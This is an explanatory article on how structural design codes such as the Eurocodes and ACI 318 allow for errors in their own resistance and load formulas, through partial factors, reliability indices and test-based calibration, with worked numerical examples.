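# Model uncertainty factors: how structural codes allow for errors in their own calculations

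## Why do structural codes need an allowance for wrong calculations?

A structural design code is a set of rules that engineers follow to show, before construction starts, that a building or bridge will be strong enough. Most of the work is calculation. The engineer estimates the forces the structure will have to carry and the forces it can carry, then compares the two. A model uncertainty factor is a margin included in that comparison. It covers the risk that the calculation gives a wrong answer even when every input is correct.

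In Europe these rules are the Eurocodes, ten standards numbered EN 1990 to EN 1999. Nine of them cover loads, particular materials, the ground or earthquakes. EN 1990 contains the safety method that the other nine share, and its British edition is BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002).

### The limit-state check

In EN 1990, an action is a load on a structure, such as wind, snow, or the weight of a floor and the people on it. Temperature changes and uneven settlement also count as actions because they force the structure to deform. An action effect is the internal force or moment that an action causes in a member, such as the bending moment in a beam. Resistance is the largest action effect the member can carry before it fails.

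A limit state is a condition beyond which the structure no longer meets a requirement. Serviceability limit states concern things like visible sagging, cracked finishes or a floor that shakes when people walk on it. Ultimate limit states concern collapse and the safety of people, and for the strength of a member the engineer has to show that

Ed ≤ Rd

where E is the action effect, R is the resistance, and the letter d marks a design value, the value that the engineer uses in the safety check.

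Engineers make design values deliberately pessimistic in two steps. The first is to choose a characteristic value, which is a cautious reference value for a load or strength. For strength, it is normally the value that 5% of the material would fall below in an unlimited series of tests. For wind and snow, it is a level that they have a 2% chance of exceeding in any one year and exceed once in 50 years on average. Self-weight varies so little that the engineer calculates it from the dimensions on the drawings and average densities.

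Characteristic values alone would leave too little margin. One batch of steel in twenty may be weaker than its characteristic strength. If the years are independent, the chance that snow exceeds its characteristic load at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The engineer therefore applies partial factors, written γ, which raise loads and lower strengths. In an invented example, a characteristic action effect of 60 is multiplied by 1.5 to give a design value of 90. A characteristic resistance of 110 is divided by 1.2 to give about 92, so the member narrowly passes.

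The word "partial" distinguishes today's factors from those in earlier codes. Calgaro (2021), in *Eurocodes reliability basics*, recalls that older, deterministic codes had "safety" coefficients that covered all the uncertainties together. With a single coefficient, nobody can tell how much of the margin is for weak concrete and how much is for unusual snowfall, or reduce one part when knowledge of it improves. To split the margin into parts, code writers have to list what can go wrong.

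### Three reasons why a beam may fail early

A reinforced concrete beam can fail below its calculated strength for several reasons. The concrete or steel may be weaker than the engineer assumed. The dimensions may differ from the drawing, with the beam slightly too shallow or the steel bars a centimetre out of place. Or the formula may not accurately describe how such a beam fails.

Better information about the beam would remove the first two errors but not the third, which a laboratory test can reveal. Suppose technicians crush samples of a beam's concrete, pull samples of its steel, and measure its width, its depth and the position of every bar. An engineer puts those measurements into the code's formula, without any safety factors, and gets a failure load of 100 kN, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The technicians then load the beam, and it breaks at 88 kN.

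If the laboratory did its work well, most of the missing 12 kN comes from errors in the formula, though measurement errors may account for a little of it. Weak material cannot explain the gap, because the engineer used the strength the technicians had measured, and wrong dimensions cannot explain it either.

Calculations can also underestimate a structure's strength, and engineers often choose simplifications that do so. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2024) gives examples in its guideline on the reliability of foundations and other ground structures. A designer may treat a joint as a free hinge when it is partly rigid. Steel design usually stops at the stress where the metal yields and ignores the extra strength it gains as it stretches further. A beam that broke at 115 kN against a prediction of 100 would be as much evidence of model error as the one that broke at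 88, though less alarming.

### Model uncertainty

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of reliability specialists, publishes a model code for probabilistic design. The chapter JCSS's *Model Uncertainties* starts from a calculation in the general form

Y = f(X₁, X₂, … Xₙ)

where the X's are the inputs (actions, strengths, dimensions), f is the formula and Y is the calculated response. The formula is usually neither complete nor exact, so nobody can predict the real response without error even when all the inputs are known. The committee attributes the difference to two things: random effects that the model neglects, and simplifications in the mathematics. When the calculation is of forces within a structure, the neglected matters include three-dimensional behaviour, variations within the material, conditions at the edges and small imperfections of shape.

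The usual way to write the error is as a multiplier:

true value = θ × calculated value

Here θ (theta) is the model uncertainty. It was 0.88 for the laboratory beam. Its value for an untested beam is unknown, so engineers treat θ as a random variable with an average and a scatter, much as they do the strength of steel.

The error can be represented as a multiplier, but JCSS also gives a version in which it is added to the calculated strength. Both versions give 88 kN for the beam already tested, since 0.88 × 100 and 100 − 12 are both 88. For a larger beam with a calculated strength of 200 kN, the multiplier gives a real strength of 176 kN, while the added error gives 188 kN. Someone has to decide which version fits, and the values of θ can't be interpreted without knowing which one was chosen.

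Model uncertainty always belongs to a particular model. If a second, more elaborate formula predicts 92 kN for the same beam and the same failure load, θ becomes 88/92, or about 0.96. Concrete beams in shear therefore have no single model uncertainty, because each value applies to one formula, with its own definition of inputs and output, and to a stated range of beams. The range matters because JCSS's *Basis of uncertainty modelling* explains that every random quantity in a reliability analysis has to relate to a defined population, and the resulting failure probability is valid only for that population. So a value of θ from small laboratory beams may be a poor guide to a deep transfer beam under a tower.

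The same chapter distinguishes model uncertainty from physical and statistical uncertainty. Physical uncertainty is the natural variation of things like wind speed and timber strength. Statistical uncertainty comes from having too few observations. For example, five tests of a new steel give only a rough idea of its average strength, however good the formula that later uses it. More tests would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not make the formula more accurate.

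Formulas for resistance and for action effects both have errors, and the Eurocodes allow for them with separate factors, γRd for resistance and γSd for action effects. Ideally, the size of each factor should come from comparing the formulas' predictions with test results.

### How much margin: β and α

To decide how large a margin should be, code writers need a measure of safety, and the one they use is the reliability index, β. It starts from the difference g = R − E. The member survives as long as g is above zero. If g follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), β is the average of g divided by its standard deviation. In other words, it counts how many standard deviations separate the average outcome from failure. The failure probability follows from it:

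Pf = Φ(−β)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the chance of landing below a given point on the bell curve. For other distributions, JCSS's *Reliability* works backwards, calculating Pf first and defining β as −Φ⁻¹(Pf).

| Reliability index β | Failure probability Pf |
|---|---|
| 1.28 | 1 in 10 |
| 2.32 | 1 in 100 |
| 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 |
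| 4.27 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4.75 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The BSI text gives a target of β = 3.8 over 50 years for the ultimate limit states of ordinary structures, a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The equivalent one-year target is 4.7. Both targets apply to one member, and in practice to one way of failing, not to a whole building. According to JRC, the second generation of EN 1990 keeps 3.8 where the consequences of failure are normal, with 3.3 for lower and 4.3 for higher consequences.

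For example, suppose a member's resistance averages 150 with a standard deviation of 12, and the largest action effect in 50 years averages 90 with a standard deviation of 10. The difference g then averages 60 with a standard deviation of √(12² + 10²), or 15.6, so the index β is 60/15.6 = 3.84.

If this member does fail, the likeliest way is for both quantities to have gone wrong together: the resistance has dropped to about 114.6 and the action effect has risen to the same figure. The resistance has moved by 0.77 × 3.84 of its own standard deviations, and the action effect by 0.64 × 3.84 of its own. The numbers 0.77 and 0.64 are the sensitivity factors, α. Each is the share of β that falls to one variable, and the variable with more scatter takes the larger share. (In EN 1990 the α of an action effect carries a minus sign, because there the danger lies upwards.)

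Working out α afresh for every beam would defeat the purpose of a simple check. EN 1990 therefore has fixed values, 0.8 for resistance and 0.7 for action effects, for use unless one side has vastly more scatter than the other. With the target of 3.8, the resistance side gets

0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04

and for a normally distributed resistance this places the design value 3.04 standard deviations below the average. Since Φ(−3.04) is about 0.0012, the real resistance has roughly a 0.1% chance of falling below its design value, or one chance in about 850. On the other side, 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66, and the action effect has about a 0.4% chance of exceeding its design value. A member weaker than its design resistance does not fail for that reason alone. A large enough load also has to arrive, which is why the target failure probability is so much smaller than 0.1%.

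The fixed values are slightly conservative. In the example they give a design resistance of 113.5 and a design action effect of 116.6, so the member fails the check even though its β of 3.84 is above the target. JRC accepts this because the rule has to be safe for a large group of structures.

Model uncertainty adds to the scatter of the resistance. Suppose that, in the example, variation in material and dimensions gives a standard deviation of 9, and the formula's own error raises the total to 12. A code writer who trusted the formula completely would use 9 and set the design resistance at 150 − 3.04 × 9, or 122.6. Because the real members would still scatter by 12, their resistance would fall below the design value about 1.1% of the time, nearly ten times as often as intended. Better control of the concrete's quality would not correct the formula's error. This calculation assumes that the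 formula is correct on average. If it tends to predict 100 for beams that actually carry 88, resistance would fall below the design value even more often.

### What the probabilities leave out

A note in the BSI text calls the failure probability and β "only notional values", for calibrating codes and comparing structures, so 1 in 14,000 is not a forecast of how many members will fail. One reason is that most partial factors in the first Eurocodes came mainly from long building experience, with probability theory as a later refinement.

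In *Annex D*, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) describes three ways to interpret a calculated probability. The first treats it as a frequency, which could be checked by counting collapses over a long period, but structural data are far too scarce for that. The second treats it as a purely formal device for reproducing the designs of successful older codes. The numbers would then have no meaning outside the procedure, and a code that assumed more scatter and permitted a correspondingly higher failure probability would be just as good. The committee prefers the third, in which a probability is a degree of belief that engineers revise as evidence arrives. According to the preface to the JCSS model code, such figures are at most "best estimates" of real frequencies, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

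They also exclude gross human error, which JCSS names as one of the main reasons calculated probabilities differ from real failure rates. If an engineer applies the right formula correctly and gets 100 kN for a beam that can carry only 88 kN, the difference is due to model uncertainty. Misplacing a decimal point or leaving out a load is a gross error, which the partial factors do not cover. EN 1990 relies instead on qualified designers, skilled builders, supervision and quality control.

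When gross errors are excluded, real structures appear to fail less often than the calculations imply. JRC attributes this to hidden safety: cautious simplifications in the formulas, load patterns more severe than real ones, dimensions that designers round up, and whole members sized for their most critical section. A low number of collapses is therefore weak evidence that any particular formula is accurate, because margins elsewhere in the design may compensate for its errors.

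## Where do codes put the allowance?

EN 1990 has a separate factor for model error on each side of the check Ed ≤ Rd. Engineers rarely see either factor in daily work because the standard also permits code writers to multiply each one into a neighbouring factor, and they usually do.

### The full expressions and the short ones

In full, BSI's text gives the design action effect as

Ed = γSd × E{γf × Frep ; ad}

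The braces hold the inputs to the calculation. Frep is the representative value of a load, either its characteristic value or, if the load is unlikely to peak at the same time as another, a reduced value. γf raises this value in case the real load is heavier. The dimensions ad usually come straight from the drawings. E{ } stands for the structural analysis that turns loads into forces and moments, and γSd raises the result because the analysis may be wrong.

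The expression for resistance has the same layout:

Rd = (1/γRd) × R{η × Xk/γm ; ad}

Xk is the characteristic strength of the material, and γm reduces it. The conversion factor η allows for differences between a test specimen and the real structure, such as size, moisture and temperature. R{ } is the resistance formula, and the engineer divides its result by γRd. Like θ, both model factors apply to the result of a calculation, not to its inputs.

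The short versions move the model factors inside the braces:

Ed = E{γF × Frep ; ad}, where γF = γf × γSd

Rd = R{η × Xk/γM ; ad}, where γM = γm × γRd

Only the size of one letter distinguishes a merged factor from the factor for the load or material alone.

| Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|
| γf | A load heavier than its representative value |
| γSd | Error in the calculated action effects and, in some cases, in the load model |
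| γF | Both of the above |
| γm | Material weaker than its characteristic strength, and random variation in the conversion factor |
| γRd | Error in the resistance formula, and deviations in dimensions unless the engineer models them separately |
| γM | Both of the above |

Even on its own, γRd covers both model error and geometric error. Steel bars that sit a centimetre out of place in a beam use up some of the same margin as an error in the formula.

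For ordinary buildings, the recommended values of γF are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as self-weight, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as snow. A note beneath the table of values allows engineers to split these factors for particular checks, with a suggested γSd between 1.05 and 1.15. Dividing by γSd leaves 1.17 to 1.29 for the permanent load itself and 1.30 to 1.43 for the variable load. EN 1990 gives no range for γRd because it leaves the material factors to the Eurocodes for each material.

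### What merging gains and loses

Merging the two factors into γF saves work because the engineer raises each load only once and compares the result of the analysis directly with the resistance. If the action effect is proportional to the load, as the bending moment in a simple floor beam is, merging them doesn't change the answer. A γf of 1.36 on the load and a γSd of 1.10 on the moment raise the moment by a factor of 1.5, as does a γF of 1.5 on the load.

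The two methods give different results when the effect is not proportional to the load. A moment may grow with the square of the load, for example, when a slender column bends and the load then pushes it further sideways. Separate factors then multiply the moment by 1.10 × 1.36², or about 2.0, while the merged factor multiplies it by 1.5², or 2.25, so merging adds margin. If an effect grows only with the square root of the load, separate factors multiply it by 1.10 × √1.36, or 1.28, while the merged factor multiplies it by √1.5, or 1.22, so merging removes part of the allowance for model error.

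EN 1990 gives a simplified rule for structures with one dominant load. The engineer applies γF to the load if the effect grows faster than the load, and to the effect if it grows more slowly. According to a note in the standard, the effect grows faster in most structures, and the exceptions are ropes, cables and membranes.

On the resistance side, the position of the factor can matter more. Some formulas for concrete use the cube root of its strength. Dividing the result of such a formula by a γRd of 1.2 lowers the resistance by 17%, but dividing the concrete strength by 1.2 lowers it by only 6%, because the cube root of 1.2 is 1.06. An annex to the standard therefore permits simplifications of this kind only where they do not reduce reliability.

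Merging also means that nobody can tell how much of the factor is for model error. Single safety coefficients had the same problem on a larger scale. This matters when engineers base a design on tests. Under EN 1990, the partial factors should then be "comparable" to those in the other Eurocodes, including the factors for model uncertainty, and a designer who doesn't know how large those are can't easily match them.

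### The second generation

The revised EN 1990 is dated 2023, but the change to the second generation of Eurocodes comes in 2027, according to *The Second Generation Eurocodes* (Formichi, 2025). Formichi chairs the European subcommittee responsible for EN 1990. The revision has one part for new structures and another for assessing existing ones, and it also covers geotechnical structures. Partial factors remain the default method.

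The most relevant change is a clearer choice about where to put the factor on the load side. Formula 8.4 applies it to the actions and formula 8.5 to their effects. Formichi explains that 8.4 is the most widely used simplification but may be unsafe where effects grow more slowly than loads, as in the square-root example. In those cases, engineers should use 8.5 or the more general 8.3. Formichi warns that requiring them to try both 8.4 and 8.5 and take the worse result leads to uneconomic designs.

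The familiar factors of 1.35 and 1.5 also remain in use, although a theoretical optimisation gave 1.20 for permanent loads, 1.60 for the loads that people and furniture put on floors, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. A background report that Formichi quotes advised caution about such a large change because of doubts about the theory, the absence of a poor safety record and the possible economic consequences. It judged that designs with the existing factors meet the target of β = 3.8 on average, "with sufficient accuracy". This evidence supports the whole factor as a compromise across many kinds of structure, but it does not establish how much of the 1.5 is there for model error.

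### Where the allowance is explicit

A few rules keep the model factor separate. EN 1992-2, the part of Eurocode 2 on concrete bridges, recommends a γRd of 1.06 for nonlinear analysis, in which a computer simulates the concrete cracking and the steel yielding as the load rises. This analysis gives the resistance of a whole structure, with many materials and possible failures acting together, so it makes sense to apply the factor to the final result. The standard combines the 1.06 with an overall factor of 1.20. Engineers who don't want to treat model error separately can instead use a single factor of 1.27, the product of the two.

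The figure of 1.06 corresponds to a small model error. For a lognormal variable, one whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, EN 1990 puts the design value at the average multiplied by exp(−αβV), where V is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. Suppose that the computer's predictions are correct on average and have a V of 5%. Suppose also that model error is only a minor source of uncertainty in the resistance, so that its α is 0.4 of the usual 0.8, or 0.32. (EN 1990 uses the same reduction to 0.4 for loads that accompany a leading load.) With β at 3.8, the factor is

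exp(0.32 × 3.8 × 0.05) = 1.06

The number is therefore reasonable if both assumptions hold, and too low if the program's errors scatter much more widely or dominate the uncertainty.

Foundation piles are another example. A pile carries its load through friction along its sides and pressure at its base, and engineers often calculate both from the measured strength of the soil. The first-generation EN 1997-1 states that the ordinary partial factors may then need correcting by a model factor above 1, and lets each country set its value. The British annex sets it at 1.4, or 1.2 if engineers load a trial pile up to the full calculated resistance. The test provides evidence about the calculation, and because the model factor is separate, the designer can reduce it without changing the margin for weak soil.

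### What does the 1.5 for concrete cover?

Eurocode 2's partial factor for concrete, γC, is 1.5. It is a merged factor, so it should contain one allowance for weak concrete and another for error in the formulas, but nobody seems able to say with authority how large each one is. Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang (2022) report in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* that an earlier review of background documents and consultation of experts produced contradictory explanations of which uncertainties the factor covers. Most of the factors for concrete came from expert judgement and calibration against older design rules. Sound background documents are missing, and the original reports are difficult to obtain.

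Eurocode 2 adds to the confusion by using the same 1.5 in most of its concrete formulas, though some are far better than others. The formulas for bending follow from well-understood physics. The formula for shear in members without stirrups (the steel links that cross a potential diagonal crack) is an empirical fit to test results, and its units do not balance. If 1.5 is right for bending, it is unlikely to be right for shear as well, unless there is an adjustment elsewhere.

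### Margins inside a coefficient

Somebody did. To bring different formulas to a similar level of reliability without changing γC, according to Slobbe and colleagues, standardisation committees adjusted the fitted coefficients of the less well understood ones. The shear formula is their example. Leaving out the effect of any compression along the member, it reads

VRd = (0.18/γC) × k × (100 × ρ × fck)^(1/3) × b × d

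where VRd is the design shear resistance, k allows for the fact that deep members are relatively weaker, ρ is the proportion of lengthwise steel, fck is the characteristic strength of the concrete, and b and d are the width and effective depth of the member. With γC at 1.5, the coefficient that matters in design is 0.18/1.5, or 0.12.

Slobbe and colleagues write the 0.18 as 0.12 × 1.5, and another coefficient, for the minimum shear resistance, as 0.035 × 1.5. This suggests that the committee settled on the design values first and then multiplied them by 1.5 so that the formula could include the standard factor, γC. If so, γC cancels out of the calculation, and the committee set the level of safety when it chose 0.12.

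The visible division by 1.5 can then be misleading. If a factory controls its concrete closely enough to justify a γC of 1.4, the design coefficient rises from 0.12 to about 0.129, and the calculated shear resistance of every member rises by 7%. But better control of the concrete does not make the formula more accurate, and much of the margin covers the formula's own error.

The printed coefficient of 0.18 lies between a best estimate and a characteristic value, and engineers could easily mistake it for either. Slobbe and colleagues compared the formula with 744 shear tests, using the measured properties of each specimen and no safety factors. The members carried on average 1.137 times the predicted load, so a formula that was right on average would need a coefficient of about 0.205. To obtain a characteristic resistance, one that only 5% of members would fall below, the researchers had to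 multiply the formula by about 0.85, which lowers the coefficient to about 0.15.

An engineer who takes 0.18 as a best estimate when assessing an old bridge will tend to underestimate the bridge's strength. One who takes it as a characteristic value will think the formula is more cautious than it is. Researchers who replace the formula with one that is right on average, but keep the 1.5, lose the margin that was in the coefficient. Slobbe and colleagues accept that adjusted coefficients may still lead to safe designs, but warn that users who don't know the background can apply the formulas incorrectly and make unsafe decisions.

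They also tried separate factors for the material and the model. Starting from the lower coefficient of about 0.15, they divided the concrete strength by 1.39 to allow for variation in the material, then looked for the model factor that would bring the designs closest to the target reliability. This factor was 1.37 and also covers errors in dimensions. Because the formula uses the cube root of the concrete strength, dividing the strength by 1.39 lowers the shear resistance only by a factor of 1.12. The combined factor is 1.12 × 1.37, or 1.53, and most of it is for the model. This is close to the familiar 1.5, but it applies to a coefficient 15% lower than the one in the code.

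### The case against covert factors

Bažant and Yu (2006) objected to the whole practice in *Reliability, Brittleness, Covert Understrength Factors, and Fringe Formulas in Concrete Design Codes*. An understrength factor is a number below 1 that lowers a calculated resistance. Concrete codes state some of these factors openly, but Bažant and Yu identified two more that the codes do not state.

One allowance is in the formula. When researchers plot test results against a formula, the results form a cloud, and a formula that is right on average passes through the middle. Code writers have often set their formulas along the lower edge, or "fringe", of the cloud. The other allowance is in the concrete strength. Designers use a value well below the average of the strength tests, and the ratio between the two is a further understrength factor.

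An invented example shows how the reductions combine. A formula predicts strengths 20% below the middle of its test data, the design strength of the concrete is 30 MPa where the tests average 38 MPa, and the code applies a factor of 0.75, the only one of the three reductions visible to its readers. If resistance is proportional to concrete strength, the design resistance is 0.8 × 0.79 × 0.75, or 0.47, of what an average member can carry.

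Bažant and Yu object that such a total mixes separate risks: scatter in the material, error in the formula, and brittleness (the tendency of some members to fail suddenly). Two members with the same overall margin may have very different combinations of these risks. They add that codes understate the material scatter by assuming that the shear and tensile strengths of concrete follow the square root of its compressive strength. This relation is realistic for averages, but taking a square root roughly halves relative scatter. A 15% variation in compressive strength therefore becomes about 7.5% in the calculated shear strength, while the real scatter in shear strength is much greater.

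One proposed remedy is for codes to disclose the allowance. A code could keep its fringe formula but state the understrength factor, the coefficient of variation of the supporting tests and the type of probability distribution. Alternatively, it could give the average formula with the same statistics, and either state the understrength factor or prescribe the probability that strength falls below the design value.

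The objection is strong, but Bažant and Yu go too far when they say that covert factors make any prediction of reliability impossible. Slobbe and colleagues estimated the reliability of the Eurocode shear formula by measuring its bias against a database of tests. However, nobody can estimate it from the code alone. The committees also had a practical reason for their choice, since a lower coefficient let them keep one factor for concrete throughout the code. They could have kept that single factor and still printed the reason for the lower coefficient beside it.

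### The American professional factor

American codes organise the margin differently. Under ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's building code, the engineer calculates a nominal resistance from the specified strengths and the dimensions on the drawings, then multiplies it by a strength reduction factor, φ. For shear φ is 0.75, which has the same effect as dividing by 1.33. (This isn't directly comparable with the Eurocode's 1.5, because the load factors and the formulas also differ.)

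The user of the code sees one number, but the researchers who calibrate it work with separate parts. They write the real resistance as

R = Rn × M × F × P

where Rn is the nominal resistance. M is the material factor, the ratio of real to specified strength. F is the fabrication factor, which compares the dimensions as built with those on the drawings. P is the professional factor, the ratio of the tested resistance to the resistance calculated from measured properties. It is the American name for the test-to-prediction ratio, and so for an observation of θ. The laboratory beam that broke at 88 kN against a prediction of 100 has a P of 0.88. If its concrete and steel had made it 5% stronger than specified, and its dimensions 2% weaker than drawn, its nominal resistance would have been 100/(1.05 × 0.98), or about 97 kN.

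Each of the three factors has an average and a scatter. Researchers combine these with the load statistics, calculate β for a range of members, and look for a φ that brings β close to its target. The approach took shape around 1980, when American researchers calculated the reliability of members designed to the codes of the time, in materials from reinforced concrete to aluminium and laminated timber. They proposed load factors for all materials and a method each material's committee could use to set its own resistance factors.

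Since φ applies to a type of failure rather than a material, a committee can set a lower φ for a poor shear formula without changing the rules for bending. Aguilar, Popok and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Evaluation of ACI 318 Strength Reduction Factor for One-Way Shear*, recall that reliability studies justified raising φ for certain members in bending and compression in 2002 and 2008. The factor for shear could not be raised because engineers had well-founded doubts about shear formulas that dated from 1963, especially for large beams and slabs with little steel. The second-generation Eurocode 2 also gives shear a separate factor, γV.

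A separate φ can still be based on poor information about model error. The professional factors for shear used to be expert estimates. After the 2019 edition of ACI 318 replaced the 1963 formulas, Aguilar and colleagues derived new professional factors from databases of shear tests. They then simulated small, medium and large members with varying amounts of steel and proportions of permanent load. Their research report contains much of the information that Bažant and Yu wanted codes to print, but the code itself still shows only φ.

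The new formulas were much more accurate and reliable across the whole range of sizes. Aguilar and colleagues concluded that φ could rise from 0.75 to 0.80 for beams with shear reinforcement, and for small and medium-sized members without it. Large members without shear reinforcement remained below the target reliability even at 0.75, and the researchers called for more tests on large beams and slabs.

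## How is a formula's error measured against tests?

The laboratory beam that broke at 88 kN against a predicted 100 kN gave one value of θ, the ratio of measured failure load to calculated load. Engineers need many such values to find the average and scatter of θ. The arithmetic takes only a few lines, but choosing the tests and deciding what to enter in the formula take longer and can change the result considerably.

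### What goes into one ratio

To get the formula's best prediction for a particular specimen, engineers enter the specimen's measured strengths and dimensions and remove every safety factor. Sýkora, Červenka and Holický (2012) set out the Eurocode 2 formulas this way in *Assessment of Model Uncertainties in the Analysis of Reinforced Concrete Structures*. They dropped the safety factor γC from the shear formula, which leaves the coefficient at 0.18. They also set the coefficient for the effect of long-lasting loads on concrete to 1, because laboratory tests are short.

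If γC stayed in the formula, a shear prediction of 100 kN would fall to 67 kN and every ratio would rise by half. Most of the apparent error would then be the code's own margin. A margin inside a fitted coefficient is harder to remove and appears in the results as bias, as in the average ratio of 1.137 that Slobbe and colleagues found for the shear formula.

The measured load also needs a definition. Nadolski and Sykora (2014), in *Uncertainty in Resistance Models for Steel Members*, note that failure can be defined by the maximum load, a strain limit or a deflection limit, and they expect more scatter with the last two. In one series of steel beam tests they review, the resistance was the lower of the maximum load and the load at which the beam had rotated by 6° at its support. A steel beam may keep gaining strength as it bends, so a different rotation limit could have given a different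 ratio for the same beam.

Only specimens that failed in the mode under study should count. Suppose a beam in a series of shear tests breaks in bending at 150 kN. Its shear strength was above 150 kN by an unknown amount, so counting it as a shear failure would make the shear formula look less cautious than it is. Where engineers are unsure which mode will govern, BSI's text of EN 1990 recommends pilot tests before the main series. It also calls for a list, drawn up before testing begins, of every property they need to measure on each specimen.

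Old test reports often lack some of those properties. Sýkora, Holický and Krejsa (2013), in *Model Uncertainty for Shear Resistance of Reinforced Concrete Beams with Shear Reinforcement*, started with 222 tests that researchers at the University of Stellenbosch had collected, and dropped 22 because the amount and strength of the stirrups were missing. They also describe excluding seven beams whose main bars had a yield strength of 820 MPa, since Eurocode 2 covers steel between 400 and 600 MPa. (Their tables still count 200 tests, not 193.)

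A missing measurement or the wrong kind of steel is a sound reason to leave out a test, because neither depends on how accurate the formula is. Leaving out a test because its result disagrees with the formula is much riskier. Monti and Petrone (2016), in *Test-Based Calibration of Safety Factors for Capacity Models*, allow the analyst to consider removing tests with excessively large errors, which they call trimming. Some of those tests may be faulty, but others may show that a member was much weaker than predicted, which is what a safety factor is meant to cover. Sýkora and colleagues applied a statistical outlier test to their 200 beams and removed none. EN 1990 is stricter than Monti and Petrone. Under EN 1990, engineers should look for an explanation when results deviate significantly from the prediction, which may involve further tests or a change to the formula.

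### Multiplying or adding the error

Engineers must choose between the multiplicative form, R = θ × Rmodel, and the additive form, R = θ + Rmodel, before summarising the results. The choice affects the scatter as well as the average. If test results for members with a strength of around 150 kN scatter by 15 kN, the additive form implies the same 15 kN scatter for a 1,000 kN member, while the multiplicative form implies 10%, or 100 kN.

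For most formulas, a constant percentage error is more plausible. A shear formula that neglects some part of a beam's behaviour will usually be wrong by more kilonewtons in a large beam than in a small one. Sýkora, Červenka and Holický found it difficult to say in general when one form is preferable. They report that engineers currently mostly use the multiplicative form for model uncertainty and the additive form for systematic measurement errors, such as a gauge that always reads 2 kN too high.

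JCSS also mentions applying the error to the inputs instead, which changes its size. If a formula uses the cube root of the concrete strength, a θ of 0.88 on the calculated resistance has the same effect as a factor of 0.68 on the concrete strength, since 0.88³ is 0.68.

With the multiplicative form, engineers usually assume that θ has a lognormal distribution. One reason is that a lognormal variable can't be negative, and neither can a failure load. The other is mathematical convenience. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

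ln R = ln θ + ln Rmodel

If θ and the calculated resistance are independent and their logarithms are both normally distributed, the sum of those logarithms is also normally distributed. The real resistance is then lognormal, and simple formulas give its average and scatter.

The lognormal assumption's convenience doesn't show that it is correct, and the assumption matters most for unusually weak members. EN 1990 sets design resistance so that the actual resistance has about one chance in 850 of falling below it. If θ has an average of 1 and a coefficient of variation of 0.2, the value with that same probability is 0.39 for a normal distribution and 0.54 for a lognormal one, so the lognormal assumption is less cautious. A database of a few hundred tests will often contain no result that low, so it can't show directly which figure is right.

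### From six tests to an average and a scatter

Annex D of EN 1990 contains the standard European procedure for comparing a resistance formula with tests. BSI will withdraw the first generation of Eurocodes on 30 March 2028, but the method will remain in use in another form. According to *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* (2026), the new Eurocode 2's annex for adjusting partial factors is a streamlined version of the Annex D procedure.

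The first five of the procedure's seven steps measure the formula's error, and the last two combine it with the variation in materials and dimensions. The procedure assumes that engineers have enough tests and have measured all the relevant properties, that the inputs are statistically independent, and that every variable has a normal or lognormal distribution.

In step 1 the engineer writes the resistance function, rt = g(X), where rt is the theoretical resistance and X is the set of inputs that affect it. In step 2 the engineer calculates rt for each specimen from its measured properties and plots it against the experimental failure load, re. If the formula were exact and complete, every point would lie on a 45° line. In practice the points scatter around the line. If they lie systematically to one side or drift away from it, the engineer has to find out whether the fault is in the tests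 or the formula.

Suppose that six specimens give the loads in the first two columns of this table, in kilonewtons.

| rt | re | re/rt | re × rt | rt² | δ | ln δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 1.10 | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1.060 | 0.058 |
| 120 | 114 | 0.95 | 13,680 | 14,400 | 0.915 | −0.089 |
| 150 | 171 | 1.14 | 25,650 | 22,500 | 1.098 | 0.094 |
| 180 | 180 | 1.00 | 32,400 | 32,400 | 0.963 | −0.037 |
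| 200 | 230 | 1.15 | 46,000 | 40,000 | 1.108 | 0.102 |
| 250 | 240 | 0.96 | 60,000 | 62,500 | 0.925 | −0.078 |
| Sum | | 6.30 | 188,730 | 181,800 | | 0.050 |

Step 3 finds the average correction, b. It is the slope of the straight line through the origin that fits the points best, in the sense that the squares of the vertical distances from the points to the line have the smallest possible sum:

b = Σ(re × rt) / Σ(rt²) = 188,730 / 181,800 = 1.038

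The specimens carried about 4% more than the formula predicted.

The plain mean of the six ratios is slightly different, at 6.30/6 = 1.05. The slope b is also an average of the ratios, but it weights each test by the square of its prediction. The 250 kN specimen therefore has 34% of the total weight and the 100 kN specimen less than 6%. The 250 kN specimen reached only 0.96 of its prediction, which pulls b below the plain mean. Swapping the ratios of these two specimens would raise b to 1.08 and leave the plain mean at 1.05.

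Fitting the slope b in this way gives a 10 kN error the same weight in a small specimen as in a large one, which makes sense if the typical error in kilonewtons is the same at every size. If errors grow in proportion to the prediction, as the multiplicative form assumes, the mean of the ratios is the more natural estimate. Annex D combines a slope suited to constant errors with a measure of scatter suited to proportional ones. This mismatch hardly matters when the specimens are of similar size, but a few very large specimens can dominate b.

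Step 4 measures the scatter that remains after the average correction. For each specimen i, the error is

δi = rei / (b × rti)

For the first specimen this is 110/(1.038 × 100), or 1.060, so it was 6% stronger than the corrected prediction. The engineer then takes the logarithm of each δ, and finds the mean and the variance of the logarithms. The mean is 0.050/6, or 0.008. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.0376, and dividing by 5, one fewer than the number of tests, gives a variance s² of 0.0075. The coefficient of variation of the error is then

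Vδ = √(exp(s²) − 1) = √(exp(0.0075) − 1) = 0.087

If the lognormal assumption holds, about two thirds of such members should therefore fall within roughly 9% of the corrected prediction. Using the plain mean instead of b would not change the 9%, because dividing every ratio by the same number shifts all the logarithms equally and leaves their spread unchanged.

If the engineer in this example removed the two lowest results, 0.95 and 0.96, as faulty tests, the plain mean would rise from 1.05 to 1.10 and Vδ would fall from 0.087 to 0.064. The same formula would then appear both more conservative and more accurate.

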